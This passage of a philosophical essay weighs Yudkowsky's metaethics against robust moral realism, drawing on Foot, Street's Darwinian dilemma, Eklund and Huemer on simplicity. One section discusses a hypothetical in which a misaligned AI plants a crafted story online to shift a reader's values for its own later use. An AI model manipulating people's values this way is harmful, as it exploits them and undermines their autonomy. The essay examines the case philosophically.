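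Yudkowsky thinks that morality can apply to people without giving them a reason to comply, and the British philosopher Philippa Foot defended a similar view in 1972. Kant had distinguished hypothetical imperatives, which depend on what a person wants, from categorical ones, which don't. "You should take the 9:15 train" is normally hypothetical, because we withdraw it if we learn that the traveller doesn't want to go. "You should keep your promise" seems categorical, because we don't withdraw it when someone says he doesn't care about promises.

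Foot noticed that rules of etiquette also seem categorical by this test. If etiquette requires a written reply to a formal invitation, a man who thinks etiquette is silly still ought, by its rules, to write one. Yet few people would say he must have a reason to write it. A rule can apply to people without giving them all a reason to follow it, as with the tax law that a resident despises. Foot thought morality might be the same, so that a man who cares nothing for other people could be cruel and unjust without being irrational.

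Foot thought morality would survive if people accepted this, though many fear it would collapse. She pointed to the people of Leningrad, who defended their city through a siege during the Second World War and didn't need to believe that reason required everyone to be loyal to it. Similarly, people who care about justice can see themselves as volunteers in a common cause. Foot later abandoned this view and argued that acting well is part of being rational. Her earlier argument still shows that someone can take morality seriously without thinking that it binds people who don't care about it.

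### Coherent eccentrics

A realist may answer that torture is nothing like bad manners, and that a torturer surely has a reason to stop. In 2009, the American philosopher Sharon Street examined this intuition using "ideally coherent eccentrics", imaginary people with very strange values who know all the relevant facts and reason perfectly. One is a version of the Roman emperor Caligula who wants only to make other people suffer as much as possible. Street thinks that people's reasons depend on their own values, so she accepts that this Caligula has every reason to torture people.

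Street thinks this sounds less monstrous when we imagine the case in full. Actual cruel people usually also want friends, or respect, or to think well of themselves, and their cruelty conflicts with these wishes. Her Caligula has no such wishes, which makes him much more like a dangerous alien than like any tyrant in history, so our intuitions about tyrants may not apply to him. We still have excellent reasons to stop him, even if he has no reason to stop.

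Street's other main example comes from the British philosopher Derek Parfit. Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except when it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday. Most people think he is irrational, which suggests that we all have a reason to avoid future agony whether or not we care about it.

Street replies that it depends on what happens when Tuesday comes. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), on Richard Chappell's blog, describes one way to understand the case, in which the man's preferences change at midnight and he regrets having booked an agonising operation for that day. Street points out that the man is then effectively in conflict with himself, since on Monday he schemes to make himself suffer on Tuesday. This conflict might be why he seems irrational. If he remains indifferent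 all through Tuesday, he has no such conflict, but then we might doubt that he is really in agony, because people in agony normally want it to stop.

These examples weaken the argument that any view without authority must be absurd. They don't refute robust realism, because someone could imagine Caligula in full detail and still be sure that he has a reason to stop. The examples also show how little separates Street and Yudkowsky in practice. Yudkowsky would say that Caligula should stop, and Street would say that he has no reason to, but both would expect him to carry on, and neither thinks that he has made a mistake by his own standard.

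### The authority to say "stop"

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith finds views like these fairly plausible but thinks they may leave out something important. He imagines finding a group of bored men beating a homeless man for fun. He would want to tell them to stop, and he would feel that he was speaking for something beyond his own will, not just telling them what he wanted or that they would regret the beating if they understood it better.

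To explain the difference, Carlsmith uses Thomas Hobbes's distinction between command and counsel. If Bob refuses chemotherapy, he may be making a terrible mistake by his own standard. You can advise him to have it, but the decision is normally his. Someone's mistake doesn't by itself give you the authority to command him.

This is a problem for some realists too. Suppose the one objective moral truth is that everyone ought to maximise pleasure. You could tell the men in the alley that they were failing to do so. That would be counsel, like telling Bob about his cancer, and it wouldn't yet explain what entitles you to demand that they stop. Carlsmith concludes that adding objective values to the world isn't enough to explain this kind of authority.

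Carlsmith suggests that it might come from norms that many different agents have reason to uphold, because the norms let each agent pursue its own aims without constant fighting. Even a paperclip maximiser might have reason to accept rules against attacking others, if others would otherwise attack it. He admits that this doesn't fully capture what he feels about the beating. The explanation also seems to fail when an agent is strong enough to take what it wants without anyone's cooperation. A robust realist thinks such an agent still has a reason not to kill people.

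### Rival versions of "ought"

The philosopher Matti Eklund raises a problem even for robust realists who can explain reasons. In *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017), he imagines a community with a word, written here as "ought*", that plays the same role in their lives as "ought" does in ours. They use it to decide what to do and to criticise people who do otherwise, but it applies to different acts.

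Suppose a realist is right that we ought to spare children, whatever anyone's attitudes. It may be just as true, and just as independent of attitudes, that we ought* to eat them. We can then correctly tell the other community that they are doing what they ought not to do, and they can correctly tell us that we are doing what we ought* not to do. Eklund (2026), in *Expressivism and Alternative Normative Concepts*, asks what follows if one person knows that she ought to do one thing and ought* to do something incompatible.

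She can't decide by asking which of the two words she ought to follow. The answer is presumably "ought", but if she asks which she ought* to follow, the answer is presumably "ought*". This symmetry troubled Yudkowsky's readers, and realism about "ought" doesn't remove it. Eklund thinks it is a serious problem for what he calls ardent realism, roughly the view that reality itself favours some ways of living over others.

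An ardent realist could try to show that the case is impossible by arguing that any word that plays the role of "ought" refers to what people ought to do, however its speakers use it. The Babyeaters' word for "good" might then mean the same as ours, and they would be mistaken in applying it to eating children. This would give realists the shared subject that Yudkowsky denies. But they would have to explain how a word's role could pick out one set of acts when its speakers consistently apply it to another. McPherson (2018), in *Ardent Realism without Referential Normativity*, argues that this theory of reference wouldn't secure ardent realism, and that ardent realists can answer Eklund's main challenge without it.

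The realist could instead say that the property we call "ought" has a special status that the property Babyeaters call "ought*" lacks. A Babyeater could agree and still ask why that status should affect what it does. The realist would have to reply that having the status just is what makes a concept the right one to act on. She may be correct, but Yudkowsky's critics objected when he ended his explanation in much the same way, by saying that we should do what is right because that is what "should" means. To accuse him of chauvinism, she has to show that her explanation has a better stopping point than his.

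## Could our deepest moral premises be mistaken?

The sixth realist claim is that we may all be wrong about what morality requires, and that even our best reflection might not correct us. A realist can add this claim wherever she stops explaining. *Some Meta-Ethical Positions*, a list of views about ethics, includes two ways this could happen. A squirrel prefers four nuts to three but will never grasp Fermat's last theorem, and we may be just as badly equipped for ethics. Or we may be like our ancestors, who had a dim sense of number and space but took ages to develop ideas such as addition and area. In that case, people could eventually find the moral truths, but nobody has yet formed the concepts those truths involve.

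Yudkowsky can accept much of this. In *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*, he compares a person's morality to a short program with an enormous output. His example is a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer, that has only six states and two symbols but writes more than 10^1439 ones before it stops. Nobody would guess that from the description, and Bob may be just as unable to see what his own standard implies about abortion. So on Yudkowsky's view, even the best human reflection might miss the truth, because we hadn't followed our starting point far enough, whereas a robust realist thinks the starting point itself could be wrong.

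### The city and the map

A commenter in *Strong moral realism, meta-ethics and pseudo-questions* defended moral realism with an example. Suppose you plan the shortest route to work by picturing a map of the city. Your calculation is about the city, even though you do it in your head and someone could describe it as drawing conclusions from premises about which streets connect. If your mental map includes a bridge that fell down last year, you can reason perfectly and still choose a route that doesn't work.

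The commenter suggested defining moral realism in the same way. When a realist asks which moral premises to accept, she thinks her question is about something outside her head. The commenter thought that Yudkowsky denies realism by this definition. It is as if someone told him that he had imagined the whole city, and he replied that there was still a fact about what his calculation would produce.

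Yudkowsky asked where the outside facts were supposed to be. The commenter didn't know, but thought mathematics had the same problem. The commenter's example was P versus NP, the open question of whether a computer could quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Checking a completed sudoku is easy, but nobody knows whether there is always a fast way to complete one, however large the grid. A researcher who can't settle P versus NP with one set of axioms will try another, because she wants to know whether P equals NP and doesn't much care what a particular list of axioms implies. Researchers are also fairly sure that P doesn't equal NP, although nobody has proved it. The commenter concluded that axioms only describe something that exists independently of them.

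Yudkowsky replied, as he later did about fairness, that axioms identify the subject. Adopting different axioms can't make 2 + 2 equal 5, because it changes the subject from whole numbers to something else. In *By Which It May Be Judged*, he adds that a person with only a rough mental picture of "0, 1, 2, …" already has the axioms implicitly, and we could recover them by asking about the picture.

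This explains how a researcher can change her axioms and still be studying the same thing. Her first list described what she had in mind poorly, and her second describes it better. Similarly, a philosopher can write down a moral principle, notice that it implies we should do something monstrous, and replace it. So the P versus NP example shows that the premises we state can be wrong, but not that the premises we were trying to state can be.

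### How far the comparison with arithmetic goes

Yudkowsky says that a conclusion follows from a set of axioms if it is true of everything that fits them, whether or not anyone can prove it. His view therefore need not conflict with Kurt Gödel's 1931 proof that any consistent set of axioms for arithmetic that a computer could list leaves some truths about whole numbers unprovable. In their strongest form, the usual axioms for whole numbers fit only one structure, so by his definition they settle every question about whole numbers, including the ones we can't answer.

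We have much less reason to think that our moral premises settle every moral question. Almost all mathematicians accept the same axioms for whole numbers, and anyone can check the results by counting pebbles. If someone's axioms implied that two pebbles and two more made five, counting them would show that the axioms don't describe the numbers we count with. People disagree far more about moral premises, and have nothing like the pebbles to check them against. The commenter thought that even aliens who had never seen separate objects would invent whole numbers, but doubted that "morality" refers to anything outside us.

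Geometry may be a closer comparison. For about two thousand years, mathematicians tried to prove Euclid's parallel postulate, which implies that through a point not on a straight line there is exactly one line parallel to it. In the nineteenth century, they discovered geometries in which this is false, and which are consistent if Euclid's is. The question of whether the postulate is true then became two questions, what holds in each geometry and which geometry describes physical space.

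If morality is like this, the human and Babyeater standards are like two geometries, and neither can be mistaken unless there is something they can describe wrongly, as a geometry can describe physical space wrongly. Robust realists think there is. The commenter's examples show what it would mean for robust realism to be true, but they aren't evidence for it. We know about the city because we have walked around it, and nobody has an equally independent way to learn moral truths.

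### Three ways to be wrong

Yudkowsky's pie example helps separate the errors his view allows from the one it doesn't. Suppose Dana has to divide a pie fairly between Zaire, Yancy and Xannon. She might make any of three mistakes.

| Source of the error | What Dana does | Yudkowsky's verdict | A robust realist's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The facts | She thinks Zaire has no feelings, so she gives him nothing. | She is mistaken about what is fair. | She is mistaken about what is fair. |
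| What her premises imply | There is only enough pie to keep one person alive. She splits it three ways and all three starve, although her own idea of fairness implies that they should draw lots. | She is mistaken about what is fair. | She is mistaken about what is fair. |
| The premises themselves | She knows all the facts, reasons perfectly, and gives the whole pie to the strongest person, because her deepest standard favours strength. | She acts unfairly, but her question wasn't about fairness, and she answered it correctly. | She is mistaken about what is fair. |

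The first two kinds of error include the false beliefs and hidden influences that could mislead Bob about abortion, as well as mistakes about what morality is. Yudkowsky thinks that if Bob opposes abortion only because he believes God's word determines what is right, his false theory has led him to accept rules that his own standard doesn't support.

Dana's last mistake is different because none of her other beliefs or values could reveal it. We can criticise her because our standard differs from hers. But on Yudkowsky's view we can't make this kind of mistake, because if our deepest standard had favoured strength, we would have used the word "fair" for giving the pie to the strongest.

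### Infallible about our deepest values?

Richard Chappell objected that this view makes us implausibly infallible. If our values determine what "right" means, each of us can know in advance that our own fundamental values are right. Chappell thinks we can sensibly doubt this, even about the values we would hold after perfect reflection.

Some readers replied that people are very bad at knowing what their fundamental values are. Chappell agreed, but said this wasn't his objection. A hiker lost in fog can be certain that she is "here" without knowing where that is, because "here" refers to wherever she is. Likewise, on Yudkowsky's view I can be sure that my deepest values are right without being sure that cruelty is wrong, since I might have misunderstood my own values. So the view doesn't encourage dogmatism about particular moral questions.

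Yudkowsky would also ask what the doubt is about. In *By Which It May Be Judged*, he treats "really better" much as he treats "should", and argues that it must refer to some particular ranking. Chappell could answer that he means the ranking that every fully reasonable agent would share, whatever it turns out to be. The doubt is then clear enough if there is such a ranking, but Yudkowsky thinks there isn't.

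The charge of infallibility is still partly fair. A Babyeater can be just as certain that its deepest values are what it calls "good". Since every possible mind has this same guarantee, it can't be evidence that any of them has discovered anything. A robust realist would take this as proof that the theory has left out what she was looking for.

Carlsmith has a related worry. If moral truth is just whatever we would end up believing, our inquiry could lead us to value maximising bricks, and maximising bricks would then be right as long as we kept valuing it. Yudkowsky doesn't hold this simple view. On his account, a mind that came to value bricks might be making a mistake, like the calculator that displays 6 for 2 + 3. But then he needs a way to tell such mistakes from moral discoveries.

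### A story written to change someone's values

A commenter in *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* tested this with a hypothetical case. An AI with bad aims is loose on the internet but isn't yet powerful. It wants your help later, so it writes a story and puts it where you will find it. You read the story, feel inspired, and change your values in the way the AI wanted. The commenter asked how Yudkowsky could call this change bad, since your own way of revising your values produced it.

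Yudkowsky's answer had two parts.

- **The story may have deceived you.** It might contain lies, or it might show you only one possible outcome when others are more likely. You would then have made an ordinary mistake about the facts.
- **The story may have led you somewhere very unusual.** Imagine all the moral arguments you could have heard and all the people you could have become. If almost all of those people would think that the story had turned you into something alien and worthless, you have gone through what Yudkowsky calls a "persuasive keyhole".

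Yudkowsky said that his proposal for AI, Coherent Extrapolated Volition, would try to prevent such a keyhole. Under this proposal, a powerful AI would act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly.

The first part is convincing, but it doesn't apply to an honest story. We also can't object to a story just because its author wanted to change people's values. Harriet Beecher Stowe wrote *Uncle Tom's Cabin* partly to make readers hate slavery, and most of us think that those she persuaded learned something.

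The second part is harder to apply. Suppose a planter's son in 1800 could have read any of a thousand sets of books. Ten would have made him an abolitionist, and the other 990 would have left him comfortable with slavery and convinced that the abolitionist versions of him had lost their minds. A simple count would treat his conversion as a keyhole. Yudkowsky can avoid this by counting only versions who have heard the best arguments on every side, but he then has to say which arguments are best and how much weight each version gets, and these are partly moral questions. He also has to leave out versions that the AI has influenced. Otherwise, an AI that controlled everything you might read could easily pass the test.

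A robust realist can say more simply that learning moves us toward the moral truth and corruption moves us away from it. But she can't observe that truth directly to tell which has happened, so she would have to ask whether the story was honest and whether she would still agree after hearing the other side, just as Yudkowsky would. Unlike him, she can add that a change might pass all these tests and still be for the worse.

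### Where reflection leads to different places

Yudkowsky concedes that the order in which we hear arguments might affect which moral views we reach, even if nobody is trying to manipulate us. Ten arguments can come in 3,628,800 orders. Suppose Ruth would conclude that torture for fun is wrong whatever order she heard them in, but half of the orders would convince her to give most of her income to strangers and the other half to put her family first.

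Yudkowsky's standard settles what Ruth should think about torture. It may also settle what she should do with her money if it includes a way to choose between the orders, such as a preference for arguments that still persuade her when she returns to them. If it doesn't, her question about money may have no answer, just as no exact number of hairs separates a bald man from one who isn't bald. A robust realist can still say there is an answer and that half of the orders lead Ruth away from it.

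A few cases like Ruth's would do little harm to Yudkowsky's view, but it would be more serious if the paths split on slavery or murder. The commenter who described the crafted story asked what Yudkowsky would say if human reflection turned out to have no coherent direction, and thought a theory of metaethics shouldn't depend on whether it had one. Yudkowsky replied that he was answering two questions. He thinks morality would still be a computation, but which computation it is may depend on facts he hasn't learned. He added that if past changes in people's values were a random walk, he would have to reconsider calling them progress.

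The answer protects Yudkowsky's theory of what morality is made of, but it makes the fixed standard less useful. If the starting point doesn't determine a direction, the standard is fixed but settles few moral questions. There could also be no single standard that covers everyone. One commenter in *Strong moral realism, meta-ethics and pseudo-questions* asked what Yudkowsky would say if it took 80,000 separate moral standards to cover everyone on Earth. Another pointed out that if humanity's extrapolated values define "should", he must take them from an exact moment in the past. Otherwise, we could change what we should do just by changing people. A small difference in the chosen moment might then change what is right.

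### Was it luck that we care about what is right?

Yudkowsky says that eating babies would be wrong even if we had evolved to approve of it. In the same thread, he agreed with most of a summary that credited our concern for morality to "a rather lucky causal history", but said that it "isn't luck at all". Another commenter objected that if right and wrong would have stayed the same however we evolved, it took a "stupendous amount of luck" for us to evolve to care about what is right.

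A third commenter defended Yudkowsky by pointing out that humans who had evolved like the Babyeaters would have used the word "right" for eating babies. Someone replied that it was still luck that we ended up with our values and not theirs.

Both positions have a point, and an image from Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) can help show why. She imagines people who set out for Bermuda and let the wind and tides steer their boat. Reaching Bermuda would be an amazing coincidence. But if they never had a destination, settled on the island where they landed, and called it "home", it would be no coincidence that the wind had brought them home, though they might still be lucky that the island had fresh water.

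On Yudkowsky's view, we are like the settlers. We gave the name "right" to something we already cared about, so it isn't a coincidence that we care about what we call "right". But evolution could have given us other values, and by our present standard we are very lucky that it didn't.

### Street's Darwinian dilemma

Street argues that natural selection has had a huge influence on our values, and that this is a problem for realists. Creatures that saw the danger of an act as a reason to do it, or kinship as a reason to attack, left few descendants. This helps explain why people nearly everywhere value their own survival, care more for their children than for strangers, and return favours. Street thinks our ancestors inherited tendencies simpler than moral judgements, like a bird's urge to feed its young, and that these tendencies shaped the judgements people later made. If we had evolved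 like lions, we might object much less to males killing another male's offspring.

A realist has to say how this process relates to the moral truths she believes in. Street thinks both possible answers are bad.

If the evolutionary forces that shaped our values have no relation to moral truth, most of our values are probably wrong. The realist may hope that careful thought has corrected them, but Street points out that we can only assess some of our values by relying on others. If evolution distorted them all, she says, the values we use to correct the others are distorted too.

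If there is a relation, the realist presumably thinks that natural selection favoured ancestors who could recognise moral truths. The philosopher Derek Parfit suggested that evolution might have selected us for our ability to respond to reasons, as it selected cheetahs for speed. Street thinks a simpler explanation is better. Parents who thought they should look after their children did so, and left more descendants as a result, whether or not the thought was true. This explanation also accounts for tendencies that many of us now reject, such as treating outsiders worse than members of our own group. It would be strange to say that people evolved this tendency because outsiders matter less.

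*Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* (Artiga, 2015) defends the idea that our moral attitudes track moral facts against the three main objections to it. Other realists accept Street's simpler explanation but deny that it makes our values unreliable. They appeal to a third factor that connects our beliefs to the truth, much as two clocks can agree because the same person set them both. For David Enoch, the third factor is survival. If survival is at least somewhat good, then evolution made us value something good by making us value what helped our ancestors survive, whether or not it gave us an ability to detect goodness.

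Skarsaune (2011) defends realism in *Darwin and moral realism* by considering whether pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad. If so, evolution gave us roughly the right values when it made us enjoy what helped us survive and value what we enjoy. If not, our values are badly wrong, and a realist should accept the sceptical conclusion. Skarsaune concludes that Street's argument gives realists no new reason to worry.

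Street objects that replies like Enoch's assume that some of our values are correct, which is what she has asked realists to explain. Her objection may be too demanding. We have to rely on some of our values to judge whether evolution led us toward the truth or away from it, just as we use our eyes to test our eyesight.

However, a Babyeater could use the same reply. It could say that eating children is good, that evolution made Babyeaters value it, and that they were therefore bound to get this right. A robust realist thinks at most one of the two species is correct. The third-factor reply explains why we would be reliable if our basic values were true, but it doesn't show that we were the lucky species. Enoch accepts that some luck remains.

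### If "right" names what we came to care about

Like Street, Yudkowsky thinks that rightness plays no part in what natural selection maximises (*By Which It May Be Judged*). According to Street, a realist should therefore conclude that most of our values are wrong. Yudkowsky avoids that conclusion because he doesn't think the moral standard is independent of our values. He can still reject particular tendencies that evolution gave us, such as prejudice against outsiders, when they conflict with other parts of our standard.

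Street says that views of this kind escape her dilemma, but only because they aren't really realist. If our actual attitudes determine what "good" refers to, other creatures can use the word in the same way but refer to something else. Neither side could then accuse the other of a mistake, because no standard independent of everyone's attitudes would show whose use was better. Street's test is whether a creature with different values would be missing anything, and Yudkowsky's distinction between what gave "right" its meaning and what makes an act right doesn't meet it.

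Yudkowsky's answer helps explain how our moral beliefs could be reliable. It requires no coincidence or special sense for moral truth, and it allows for nearly every moral mistake we know people have made. Abolitionists, for instance, could argue against slavery without showing that everyone's deepest values were wrong.

A robust realist would expect the same history, since if all our deepest values were wrong, we would have nothing left to correct them with. She therefore can't point to a case where they were all wrong, and her main evidence that they could be is that the doubt makes sense to her. Someone like Chappell uses "right" for a standard that might condemn even our deepest values, and so would think Yudkowsky is talking about something else. Most moral arguments are about which of the things people already care about should come first, so they don't raise the question of whether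 our deepest values are wrong.

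## If moral truths are objective, should we expect them to be simple?

If evolution gave us our values, we have no reason to expect them to be simple. We care about our children, our reputations, fair shares, jokes and much else, and each concern has its own history. A robust realist thinks that moral truth doesn't depend on this history, so it might be much simpler than our values. Some people think she should even expect it to be simple.

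Toby Ord suggested in January 2010, in the comments on *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome*, that moral realism fits well with simple values. LessWrong readers used "complexity of value" for the claim that the things we care about can't be reduced to one or a few simple rules. Ord thought this claim fit well with anti-realism. If value depends on what humans are like, it can be as complicated as humans are without violating Occam's razor.

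Ord complained that many LessWrong posts gave the second pair almost no chance, although more philosophers favoured realism than anti-realism in the PhilPapers survey. He thought experts in metaethics disagreed too much for anyone to be more than 70% sure either way, yet LessWrong readers typically wrote as if 98% sure of anti-realism. Another commenter replied that realism had a much smaller lead among specialists in metaethics. Ord said this made little difference, because a non-expert still had no good reason to be 95% sure.

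The PhilPapers survey covered realism but not whether value is simple, so it supports only part of his complaint. Suppose someone is 60% sure of realism and thinks that, if it is true, there is a 20% chance that value is simple. She should give Ord's second pair a probability of 12%, which is low but well above zero.

### The argument from Occam's razor

Ord didn't spell out why realism and simplicity belong together. The argument probably goes like this.

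1. If realism is true, what is valuable is a feature of the world that doesn't depend on us.
2. An account of what is valuable is therefore a hypothesis about the world.
3. Other things being equal, simpler hypotheses about the world deserve more credence.
4. So, other things being equal, simpler accounts of value deserve more credence.

An anti-realist's account of human values is also a hypothesis about the world. But she already believes in human brains, which are extremely complicated, so saying that value is whatever those brains care about adds little to her picture of the world. A realist who believes that friendship, honesty and beauty are good regardless of what anyone thinks has to add the goodness of each one separately.

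We can measure the length of an account in bits, where each bit answers one yes-or-no question. Suppose that each added bit halves an account's probability before we look at any evidence. An account of 20 bits then starts out 2^100 (about 1.27 × 10^30) times as probable as one of 120 bits. Any real account would be far longer, because it would have to specify what pleasure or friendship is, but only the difference in length affects this ratio. A hundred bits is a small difference, since computers usually store English text at eight bits per character and the words "and fairness" therefore take up 96.

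Evidence can overcome this handicap. A moral intuition that is ten times as likely on the longer account as on the shorter one would cut the shorter account's lead by a factor of ten, and 31 such intuitions would put the longer account ahead if they were independent of each other. Moral intuitions often aren't independent, though. Someone brought up to value loyalty may feel strongly about promises, friends and country because of that upbringing.

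The figure of 2^100 also compares only two individual accounts. If every string of bits counts as an account, there are 2^100 times as many accounts of 120 bits as of 20 bits, which exactly cancels the shorter account's advantage. If we know only that the true account is between 1 and 1,000 bits long, the halving rule makes every length equally likely, so there is a 98% chance that the true account is longer than 20 bits. Huemer (2009), in *When Is Parsimony a Virtue?*, makes the general point that someone can consider each simple theory more probable than each complex one without thinking that nature is probably simple. A realist could therefore accept the whole argument above and still expect value to be complex.

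### Choosing axioms

Yudkowsky couldn't give the anti-realist's reply, because he denies that facts about humans help to make an act right. In *Strong moral realism, meta-ethics and pseudo-questions*, he rejected the argument for a different reason. He thinks we are right to prefer simpler hypotheses about what causes physical events, but that we have no similar reason to prefer simpler axioms. Mathematicians may find short axioms more beautiful, but that doesn't make the axioms more likely to be true.

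Chess has more rules than noughts and crosses, but that doesn't make it any less likely that bishops move diagonally. If you watched strangers play an unfamiliar game and tried to work out the rules, you would be right to try simple rules first, because you would be explaining what the players did. Once you knew the rules, deleting a few wouldn't improve them, because you would then have a different game.

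Likewise, someone who crosses freedom off Yudkowsky's list has changed the subject, not found a more probable theory of what is right. But we can't inspect the list, so we have to guess what is on it. That guess is a hypothesis about our own brains, like the one you formed about the strangers' game, so Occam's razor applies to it. Evidence about how people think could still easily outweigh the preference for a simpler hypothesis.

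Roko noticed the same thing about Yudkowsky's list but drew the opposite conclusion. He wrote that nobody who holds this view prefers a list of goods because it is short. They would choose one by asking what a simulated human brain, with its factual errors corrected, would decide in reflective equilibrium, when its judgements and principles fitted together. They also would not revise the list in the light of evidence, since they want it to stay the same. Roko saw this as another way in which Yudkowsky's "realism" behaves just like anti-realism. Yudkowsky replied that it might only show that moral facts are logical. His reply is more convincing, because Roko's test would also imply that there are no facts in arithmetic.

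A robust realist needn't accept Yudkowsky's reply to Ord, though. She thinks that choosing between moral standards is more like asking which geometry describes physical space than like choosing between board games, and physicists do count simplicity in favour of an answer to the geometry question. Roko thought that realists who apply Occam's razor to morality are much more extreme than most of the philosophers in the survey. But hedonist philosophers, who think that pleasure is the only thing that is good for us in itself, often count it in their theory's favour that it is simpler than a list of several goods.

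### When is simplicity evidence?

These hedonists need a reason to think that simplicity is a guide to truth in ethics, and not just in astronomy. Huemer examined four explanations of why it is a guide in science. The one he favours starts with a case where your lamp and computer go off at the same moment. You suspect a power cut rather than a burnt-out bulb and a computer crash. The power cut is the simpler explanation because it involves one cause instead of two.

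Now suppose you leave both the light and the computer on, go away for six months, and find them off when you return. A power cut is still the simpler explanation, but it is no longer the better one, because the power cut would have to have started in the last few hours, while the bulb and the computer could have failed at any time in the six months. Huemer concludes that simplicity counted in the first case only because a power cut would have to turn both off together, as happened, while separate failures could have happened at any two times.

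The table lists all four explanations, with an assessment of whether each would help someone who prefers a short list of goods. Huemer didn't discuss that question.

| Why prefer simpler theories? | An example from science | Does it favour short lists of goods? |
|---|---|---|
| The preference has worked well so far. | Scientists value simplicity, and their theories make successful predictions. | Hardly. Moral philosophers have no comparable record. |
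| Complexity has a lower limit but no upper limit. | An astronomer can always suggest one more planet, so the probabilities must shrink eventually. | Yes, but only eventually. Three goods could be more likely than one. |
| There are more complex theories than simple ones. | A theory with 83 unseen planets has many more versions than a theory with one. | It favours each short list over each long one, but doesn't make value likely to be simple. |
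| Simple theories take bigger risks. | A straight line fits fewer sets of points than a curve does. | Only if the short list fits the evidence. |

Huemer tested the explanations on two other disputes, one between physicalists, who think mental states are nothing over and above physical states, and dualists, who deny it, and the other about whether properties such as redness exist as well as red things. He found that none of the four supported the simpler side in either dispute, and concluded that this kind of simplicity typically has no value as evidence in philosophy. Lange (2022), in *How Simplicity Can be a Virtue in Philosophical Theory-Choice*, notes that the philosopher Elliott Sober also reached a negative conclusion.

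Part of Huemer's case doesn't carry over to ethics. He argued that the lack of an upper limit on complexity is irrelevant to physicalism and dualism because they don't belong to an endless series of theories, such as those that posit one new planet, two new planets, three, and so on. Lists of goods do form such a series, since we can always add another good.

He was also discussing how many kinds of thing a theory posits. By that measure, a hedonist has no advantage over a pluralist, who thinks several things are good in themselves. They agree that pleasure, friendship and knowledge exist, and disagree only about which of them are good. If both are non-naturalists, they also agree that goodness is a special property. The pluralist just needs a longer rule to say which things have it.

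Bradley (2017), in *Philosophers should prefer simpler theories*, thinks Huemer was wrong even about the mind. If physicalism is true, every physical effect has a physical cause. Some dualists agree, but others think that minds sometimes move matter. A physical effect without a physical cause would therefore refute physicalism but not dualism as a whole, so if every physical effect does seem to have a physical cause, physicalism becomes more probable. Bradley sees no difference in principle between simplicity in philosophy and in science, although it is often harder to apply in philosophy.

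Both philosophers accept that a simple theory gains support when it survives a test it could have failed. In ethics, the nearest thing to a test is usually a considered judgement about a case. The British philosopher W. D. Ross gave an example in 1930. Suppose keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good, while breaking it to help someone else would produce 1,001, with every side effect counted. Anyone who thinks we should always produce the most good must say we should break the promise. Ross thought it obvious that such a small gain wasn't enough to justify breaking it, and warned against a "hastily reached simplicity".

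A utilitarian could reply that our intuition is unreliable here, because broken promises usually do more harm than this one. So the weight a realist gives to simplicity depends partly on how much she trusts ordinary moral judgements. If Street's Darwinian argument has made her suspicious of them, she can more easily accept a simple theory that conflicts with many of them. But she then has less evidence overall, and can't say her simple theory has passed the test.

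### Who has held each combination?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* frames the question of simplicity as whether values such as happiness, liberty and friendship all reduce to one "super value" or are distinct. Each answer has had supporters among both moral realists and anti-realists.

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick was a realist who thought that pleasure, or desirable experience, is the only ultimate good. He also thought it self-evident that one person's good matters no more than another's "from the point of view of the Universe". Even Sidgwick didn't reduce ethics to a single principle, because it seemed equally evident to him that each person has reason to put their own happiness first, and he never managed to reconcile the two.

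The contemporary philosopher Sharon Hewitt Rawlette is also a realist and a hedonist, but she doesn't rely on Occam's razor. She argues that we learn what goodness and badness are from how pleasure and pain feel. If she is right, value is simple because of its nature, not because simple theories are generally more probable.

G. E. Moore thought that goodness is simple in a different sense. He believed it was a single property with no parts, so nobody could define it. But he also believed that many different things are good, above all affection between people and the enjoyment of beauty. He added that the value of a whole can differ from the total value of its parts, so we can't work out how good something is by adding up the value of each part. Moore's view shows that a realist can accept that goodness is a simple property and still need a very long account of what is good.

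Ross, who gave the promise example, is an even clearer case. His list of basic duties included keeping promises, making up for wrongs, gratitude, justice, helping others, improving oneself and not doing harm. He had no formula for ranking them when they conflict, so a full account of what to do would be much longer than the list. Yet he thought these principles were as much a part of the fundamental nature of the universe as the truths of geometry and arithmetic.

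Some utilitarians have been anti-realists. J. J. C. Smart thought that basic moral principles express attitudes, and defended utilitarianism by appealing to his readers' benevolence. R. M. Hare argued that anyone who used moral words consistently and knew the facts would want to satisfy everyone's preferences, counting them equally. Hare's rule is short even though people's preferences are complicated, because it refers to the preferences without listing them.

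| | Value is simple | Value is complex |
|---|---|---|
| **Realist** | Sidgwick, Rawlette | Moore, Ross, and Yudkowsky if minimal realism is enough |
| **Anti-realist** | Smart, Hare | Many LessWrong readers in 2010, and Yudkowsky if he has to pass Street's test |

Yudkowsky clearly belongs in the right-hand column, but his row is disputed. He is a minimal realist, but his view fails Street's test of whether a creature with different values would be missing anything. He came close to admitting that both labels could fit. When a commenter in *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* said that moral realism was nonsense, Yudkowsky replied that the premises are built into the phrase "moral claim". He offered this as a reason why someone with exactly the same beliefs as the commenter might call themselves a realist, not as a contradiction.

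Even without Yudkowsky, the table includes at least one philosopher for each combination of realism or anti-realism with simple or complex value. Unless some of these philosophers contradicted themselves, realism doesn't entail that value is simple, and anti-realism doesn't entail that it is complex.

Ord's claim is consistent with this, because he said only that the views go together well. One view can make another more likely without entailing it. Suppose you are 50% confident in realism, and you think there is a 30% chance that value is simple if realism is true and a 10% chance if it is false. If you discover that value is complex, your confidence in realism should fall to about 44%. With numbers like these, the complexity of value is a weak argument against realism. It would be a strong one only for someone almost certain that objective values had to be simple.

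### Could a simple property be what everyone means by "right"?

Some realists have another reason to want value to be simple. They think people with very different moral views are still talking about the same thing, and reference magnetism could explain how. On this theory, raised earlier in connection with Moral Twin Earth, words tend to refer to especially fundamental properties.

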